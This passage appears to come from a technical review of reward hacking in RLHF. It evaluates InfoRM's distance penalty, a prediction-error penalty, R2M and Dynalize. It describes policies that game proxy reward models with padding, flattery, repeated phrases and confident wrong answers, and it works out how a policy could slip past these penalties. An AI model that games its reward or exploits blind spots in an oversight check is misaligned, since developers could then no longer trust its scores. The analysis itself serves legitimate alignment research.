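$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(g(z_w) - g(z_l)\big) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid c,y)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

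The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second has the same form as the penalty on codes in a variational autoencoder and penalizes the code for carrying information about the text. InfoRM trains this limited code to predict which response annotators prefer, rather than to reconstruct the input as a variational autoencoder does. This arrangement, called an information bottleneck, should remove details unrelated to preferences. But, like the causal part of CausalRM's hidden state, the code may still encode response length if annotators tend to choose longer answers.

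Miao and colleagues tested the reward model using Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxy models and PPO training. In one version, they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. The gold model provides an independent check of InfoRM's bottleneck but not of the distance penalty, which was introduced later.

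### Penalizing distance during reinforcement learning

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, noticed that hacked responses had unusual codes. They collected responses from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and computed the mean and covariance of their codes. During PPO, they subtracted a multiple of each new code's Mahalanobis distance $D_M(z)$ from that mean:

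$$r_{\mathrm{pen}}(c,y) = r(c,y) - \gamma\,D_M(z)$$

The policy thus trained directly against the penalty. Miao and colleagues tested the penalty with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. Each table cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy with the distance penalty won and lost, and the rest were ties. All policies used InfoRM as the reward model, so the differences come from the penalty.

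| Test prompts | Llama 2, against no penalty | Llama 2, against KL penalty | Mistral, against no penalty | Mistral, against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 15.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 18.6 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 44.8 / 17.7 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 27.3 | 45.4 / 24.1 | 36.7 / 28.2 |

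The first two rows contain mostly ordinary requests for help, and the last two contain mostly requests that raise safety concerns. The distance penalty added little on ordinary requests with Llama 2, but it clearly helped on the safety prompts, where performance with InfoRM alone had declined somewhat late in training. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest on ordinary requests. Miao and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty restricts how the policy chooses each token, while the distance penalty lets it reword a response as long as the response's code stays normal.

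They also argue that subtracting the penalty gives a worst-case estimate of the reward. If the true reward is linear in the code and its weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, the lowest possible reward for a response is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a similar distance. The derivation treats the two responses in each preference pair as independent, even though they answer the same prompt. The penalty would then be small in directions where codes vary between prompts but hardly within a pair, although the comparisons provide little information about the reward in those directions.

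### Checking for hacking without the distance

Miao and colleagues had no gold score in the 2025 experiments, so they used GPT-4 to compare responses throughout training and to label responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, overly cautious or far off topic. Neither judgement uses the distance, so both are independent of the penalty. In the comparisons, win rates fell late in training with an ordinary reward model but stayed more stable with InfoRM and its penalty. GPT-4 also labelled fewer of the penalized policy's responses as hacked.

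However, the three criteria describe obvious faults. A confident answer with a false dosage isn't repetitive, cautious, or off topic, so GPT-4 could label it as normal. GPT-4 might be less likely to prefer such an answer in a comparison, but only if it detected the error.

Other evidence in the same work is circular. Miao and colleagues report that few of the penalized policy's responses were outliers by Mahalanobis distance, but the policy was trained to keep that distance small. They also used InfoRM's codes to compare how well other reward models prevent hacking, citing a limited budget. A policy whose hacks had normal codes would do well on both measures.

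A distance is more reliable as a measure when the policy isn't trained to optimize it. Miao and colleagues also trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and used the share of outliers only to decide when to stop. The policy therefore got no reward for hacks that the measure missed, and the result was better than with a KL penalty.

### Errors that would keep a normal score

Suppose an answer to a math problem follows the usual steps and format but contains an arithmetic error. Its hidden state may be almost as easy to predict as the correct answer's, so the penalty for unusual hidden states would lower both rewards by about the same amount.

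InfoRM computes the reward and the distance from the same code. If the bottleneck discards the difference between a correct and a false dosage, both answers have the same code and therefore the same penalized reward. Caution's target comes from an intermediate layer of an ordinary reward model, and that layer may still contain details that the final score ignores. But Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states don't reliably correspond to hacked responses. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of those hidden states, while caution uses a prediction error and a different reward model, so the finding doesn't refute caution. It is still a reason to test caution on labelled hacks.

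The distance formula also allows severe hacks. Suppose the code has 128 numbers and ordinary codes follow a Gaussian. An ordinary response then lies about $\sqrt{128} = 11.3$ standard units from the mean, in the thin shell that forms the typical set. Moving to three standard deviations along one direction raises the distance to only 11.7. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, this lowers the reward by less than 0.04 points. Each further standard deviation lowers it by at most another 0.1, however far the policy has already moved. If the reward rises linearly in some direction by more than 0.1 per standard deviation, the penalty never stops the policy from moving further in that direction.

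The formula also gives higher rewards to codes near the mean, where no ordinary response lies. A response exactly at the mean would receive 1.1 points more than a typical one with the same proxy reward. A two-sided penalty, which also applies to unusually small distances, would remove this advantage.

Miao and colleagues' measurements gave no sign that their policies kept moving indefinitely in either direction. Their reward is a nonlinear function of the code, and a policy can reach only codes that some text produces. The calculation therefore identifies what a longer or stronger optimization might exploit, rather than what happened in their tests.

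### Good answers that look unusual

Reinforcement learning is meant to produce better responses than the original model wrote, so some of the best ones should be unusual. InfoRM's code is meant to keep information that predicts human preferences, and an exceptionally good answer may well therefore have an unusual code. The penalty for moving in a single direction is small, so it would barely reduce the reward for an answer three standard deviations better than average, or for a hack that moved equally far.

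Caution probably penalizes unusual responses more heavily, because it squares the error and gives it most of the weight. A correct proof by a rare method could score lower than an ordinary one, and a correct answer in an unexpected format almost certainly would. This matters little on GSM8K, where one correct answer is as good as another, but it matters much more in research or creative writing, where a better answer may have to differ from the usual ones.

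Neither group measured how often its penalty rejects good but unusual answers. Researchers could test this directly in mathematics by collecting correct solutions that use common and rare methods, mixing them with typical wrong answers, and counting how often the penalty places a wrong answer above a correct one.

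## Whether reward-model penalties share the weaknesses of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector fails whenever it gives an abnormal input a normal score. The same mistake in a reward penalty may do no harm, because the reward model may also score the output low, or the optimizer may never find it. Reward hacking survives the penalty if four premises hold for the same outputs:

1. The penalty is low on some unacceptable outputs.
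2. The proxy reward is too high on some of those outputs.
3. The optimizer can reach them.
4. No other term of the training objective corrects the error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the true reward $u$ as the proxy reward plus an error, $u(c,y) = r(c,y) + \varepsilon(c,y)$. The reward model overrates a response when $\varepsilon$ is negative. Subtracting the true reward from the penalized reward gives

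$$r_{\mathrm{pen}}(c,y) - u(c,y) = -\varepsilon(c,y) - \lambda\,a(c,y)$$

If the reward model overrates an answer by 3 points and the penalty takes off 0.4, the penalized reward is still 2.6 points too high. A penalty therefore fails when it is small compared with the reward model's error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists finding the conditions under which a proxy is safe to optimize as one of the most important open problems in the field.

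### Unacceptable outputs with a low penalty

The experiments on caution show directly that bad answers can receive low penalties. When Yu and colleagues chose among 512 answers by prediction error alone, the least penalized answer was wrong on 19.7% of GSM8K problems and 77.9% of BigBench-Hard problems. Many of the harder problems may have had no right answer among the 512, but a wrong answer still received the lowest penalty.

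One objection is that most of the evidence against anomaly detectors comes from images, whereas a reward model's hidden states come from a pretrained language model and represent meaning as well as surface form. The reward model also reads the prompt, so its hidden states can reflect whether an answer fits the question. Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were outliers in InfoRM's latent code for four language models and 15 data sets, which supports this objection.

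*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, which introduced the R2M method in January 2026, provides more support. The researchers collected a policy's responses to 100 prompts during reinforcement learning and sorted them by hand into eight hacked and eight normal responses per prompt. They averaged the policy's last-layer hidden states over each response and compared these averages by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.75 between normal responses, 0.67 between hacked ones, and 0.45 between a hacked response and a normal one.

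These averages give a rough idea of how well a fixed distance penalty could work. If each response's vector is scaled to length one and the averages cover only pairs of different responses, the average squared distance from the mean of the normal responses is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ for normal responses and $1 - 2(0.45) + 0.75 = 0.85$ for hacked ones. A penalty proportional to this squared distance would be, on average, more than three times as large for hacked responses as for normal ones.

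However, people can pick out only the hacks they recognize, so the comparison leaves out wrong answers that look right. Training also put no pressure on the policy to keep its hidden states normal, since the reward didn't depend on them. Finally, the comparison was between responses to the same prompt, whereas a working detector has to allow for the much greater variation between prompts.

Better features and access to the prompt change which outputs a penalty misses, but it can still miss some. CARP's score, which uses both, usually recognized padding and flattery but couldn't tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's proof that no score detects every anomaly also applies to scores computed from hidden states, although it doesn't show that the undetected outputs are harmful.

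R2M reports that the policy's hidden states for the same response changed considerably during training. This is another problem for a fixed detector, because one fitted to the early policy's hidden states could come to flag ordinary responses. Caution and InfoRM avoid this problem because they use a reward model whose weights stay fixed.

### Hacks that read like ordinary answers

Only some documented hacks are plainly abnormal. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes responses from a policy trained by PPO. One strings aerospace terms together into a largely meaningless text, which a penalty on unusual responses might well catch. Another discusses Caribbean travel at length but never gives the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user asked for. Each of its sentences could come from a good answer. The rewriting instructions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025),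 a work on biases in preference models, describe a similar fault, in which an answer sounds comprehensive because it mentions many aspects of a topic but gives little detail on any of them.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks without checkable answers. In one, the model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. In both tasks, the reward models' scores kept rising, while scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell.

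A second language model searched for patterns that the reward models seemed to score highly, and listed 20 for counselling. Replies asked several questions at once, told patients what they had "really" realized, restated their words at length, or explained the psychology behind an exercise when nobody had asked. The stories had needless epilogues and stakes that grew to a cosmic scale. Almost all of these patterns leave the text fluent. The clearest exception is the garbled fragments and stray foreign characters inserted into stories. By the end of training, more than 90% of the counselling replies contained at least one of the 20 patterns, and the average reply contained more than four.

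Some of these patterns may not be faults. A language model wrote the list, and some items, such as cautiously phrased questions, are partly a matter of taste. The score on the counselling benchmark, on which a language model rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6, fell by 0.30 points between the best checkpoint and the last part of training. About half of that drop came from one of the five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas. Clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12, so in this case the hacking damaged the style of the replies more than their content.

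The evidence for confident errors comes from caution instead. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by the penalty alone gave twice as many right answers as selecting by the penalty combined with the reward model (22.1% against 11.0%). Provided both methods chose from the same candidates, the combined score led to a wrong answer on at least 11% of all problems even though a right one was available. The penalty rated those wrong answers as less typical than the right ones, but not by enough to outweigh the reward model's error. Reward hacking therefore still occurred with this penalty, even under best-of-N.

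### What sampling and training can reach

Policy training can make a rare pattern common, whereas best-of-N only selects among responses the original model generates. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling runs without penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training on stories, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

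They also found that the model increasingly named the internet forum that the prompts came from in the reasoning it wrote before each story. The share of these texts that named the forum rose from 1% at the start to 59% at the end. Producing the same change by selection would take at least 89 samples per prompt, even if the selection always favoured texts that named the forum. The reward model scored only the finished stories, so this habit spread without any direct reward.

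A direct test of the argument would train a language model against a reconstruction or prediction error and measure the true reward independently. None of the language-model studies discussed so far did this. InfoRM comes closest, but its penalty is the distance from an average code rather than a reconstruction or prediction error, and the criteria GPT-4 used to judge hacking covered only obvious faults. DOSER trained policies against a denoising error, but those policies controlled simulated robots.

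Caution would be a convenient penalty for such a test. Researchers could train a policy against it on mathematics problems with known answers and record how often the policy gives wrong answers with low prediction error. If these answers became more common during training while the penalized reward also rose, the policy would be exploiting the blind spot. If their frequency stayed flat over a long run, the argument would be much weaker for this penalty.

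### The KL penalty and flatter solutions

The KL penalty is the most common additional term. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) writes the penalty for a single response as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the initial model's. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) points out that this penalty can become negative for a bad answer. If the policy has become ten times less likely than the initial model to write a bad answer but still writes it, the logarithm is −2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answer then gains 0.23 points. This bonus only pulls the policy back towards the initial model, and the average penalty over all responses can't be negative. The bonus could still matter in training if the reward model also overrates the answer.

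The small penalty for a widespread habit is a bigger problem. Raising the share of texts with some feature from 1% to 59% requires a divergence of about 2.0 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$, this means a penalty of 0.1 reward points per response, so the change increases the training objective if the habit raises the average proxy reward by more than that. Baldo and colleagues included a KL regularizer in their training loss, and the hacks still spread, but they don't specify the reference model or test other regularizer strengths.

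Terms other than abnormality penalties may do better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients during training, which steers the policy towards flat solutions, where small changes to its weights make little difference to the objective. The paper derives a connection between flatness and the reward model's accuracy and also finds it in experiments. Its method achieved higher GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty and prevented a policy from hacking a language model that graded mathematics. This is good evidence that such a term can reduce hacking, but a habit such as writing long answers might still survive, since a small change to the weights would leave the answers long.

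### Updating the reward with R2M

R2M changes the reward model during training. An added module combines the policy's current hidden states with the reward model's representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer, which limits the computation needed. Each training pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to the same prompt, and an extra loss term spreads the scores further apart.

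The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses. All rows except the first use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 22.6% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| R2M module added but not trained | 24.4% | 27.4% |
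| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 38.2% |

Hidden states thus helped only after the reward model had learned to use them. The result for the untrained module is weak evidence about fixed penalties, because that module has learned nothing, whereas caution's predictor and InfoRM's encoder are trained before they are fixed. After training, R2M's accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

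One weakness of R2M is that the reward model's own scores decide which response in a training pair counts as better, so a reward model that overrates apologies would label an apologetic response as the preferred one. The rise in accuracy suggests that such errors didn't dominate in these runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also proves that using hidden states reduces an upper bound on the reward model's error, but reducing an upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

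R2M is somewhat encouraging for a fixed penalty because the hidden states contain information about known hacks. But R2M used that information to adjust the reward as the policy changed, so its results don't show that a penalty set in advance would keep working.

### Adding penalties during training with Dynalize

Baldo and colleagues designed Dynalize to find new hacks while training continues. Every five steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their proxy rewards. It looks for faults in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and describes each as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A new rule has to have evidence from at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every response against the current set of rules $B_t$, and the reward becomes

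$$r_t(c,y) = r(c,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in B_t} h_j(c,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response breaks rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Dynalize drops a rule when no response in a step breaks it.

The table shows the benchmark scores. The scale runs from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
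|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize ended with lower proxy rewards, as expected if it removed some ways of raising the proxy without raising quality. GLM 5.2 also judged both benchmarks, and its judgments could favour a policy trained on its own rules. For counselling, two other language models rated the same conversations and found similar or larger gains.

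Next, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the training responses. The better response in each pair had a high proxy reward and broke no rules, while the worse one broke at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the counselling reward model. Its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell.

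Baldo and colleagues describe the hacks in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but several recurred in the retrained model, including stacked questions and long restatements of the patient's words. Many of the original rules targeted padding, whereas some of the new hacks were too brief, such as one-word replies like "Night." that ended a conversation without any warmth.

Any safeguard that developers complete before training starts may miss patterns that emerge during training. By step 50, Dynalize had accepted only six of its 20 counselling rules, and it added the last at step 187. Some of the patterns it penalized later may have existed earlier, because Dynalize can add only one rule at a time. Even so, a list frozen at step 50 would have left out most of the patterns it eventually penalized.

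Unlike such a list, a fixed reconstruction penalty can respond to a fault that nobody has described. It would probably have flagged the garbled fragments at once, whereas Dynalize has to wait until a fault appears in its samples. The fixed penalty seems much less likely to flag a second question at the end of a reply. Baldo and colleagues didn't compare Dynalize with a fixed penalty of either kind, so the size of the difference is unknown.

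### Which detector failures carry over

The failure with the most experimental support is excess range, in which a network reproduces inputs far from its training data. Yu and colleagues found that their most accurate predictors led to worse choices than less accurate ones, and they attribute this to predictors that also matched the features of unfamiliar responses. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a base language model reconstructed the main hidden states of a reward model about as accurately as those of the base model, so their error was also low on a network they had not been trained on. However, the two networks are closely related, and the comparison didn't involve hacked responses. Outside language models, Yu and colleagues cite both positive and negative results for prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. Reward penalties could plausibly share this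 failure, but this has not been shown.

Whether a reward-model penalty shares the weaknesses of anomaly detectors depends on the score it uses. In experiments, language models give repetitive text a high likelihood, so a penalty on low likelihood misses it. A penalty based on errors in predicting a reward model's hidden states may miss it too, since the hidden states of a tenth identical sentence may be easy to predict. InfoRM offers some evidence against this, because the responses GPT-4 labelled as hacked tended to have unusual codes, and GPT-4 counted heavy repetition as a sign of hacking. But that evidence may not apply to caution's predictor, which lacks InfoRM's training on human preferences, and that training should help separate repetitive text from good answers.

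Penalizing atypical responses fails in a different way under optimization. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is ordinary, and so is a single story that contains the word "galactic". These features are a fault only when most responses share them, which a penalty that scores each response separately can't detect. A test on batches could detect this by comparing how often the feature appears before and after training. Baldo and colleagues tried something similar within conversations. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model's input would include earlier replies that began in the same way, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell. They have shown this collapse for policies trained against a reward model alone. It could plausibly also occur under a reconstruction penalty, because each response could still have a normal reconstruction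 error.

The case that these penalties suffer from misestimation, in which a generative model wrongly gives anomalies a high density, is the weakest. Caution and CARP don't estimate densities, so the evidence for this failure doesn't extend to their scores. InfoRM's distance is more vulnerable because it summarizes the normal codes by their mean and covariance, as if they followed a single Gaussian. Suppose refusals and helpful answers are equally common, and along one direction their codes center on −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. The overall variance is then 10, so a typical code lies about 0.95 standard deviations from the mean. A code of 0 lies exactly at the mean, even though hardly any normal response has it. A response that falls between a refusal and an answer would therefore get a smaller penalty than a typical response of either kind. This failure is plausible if InfoRM's codes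 form such clusters, which researchers could check by comparing the codes of refusals and helpful answers.
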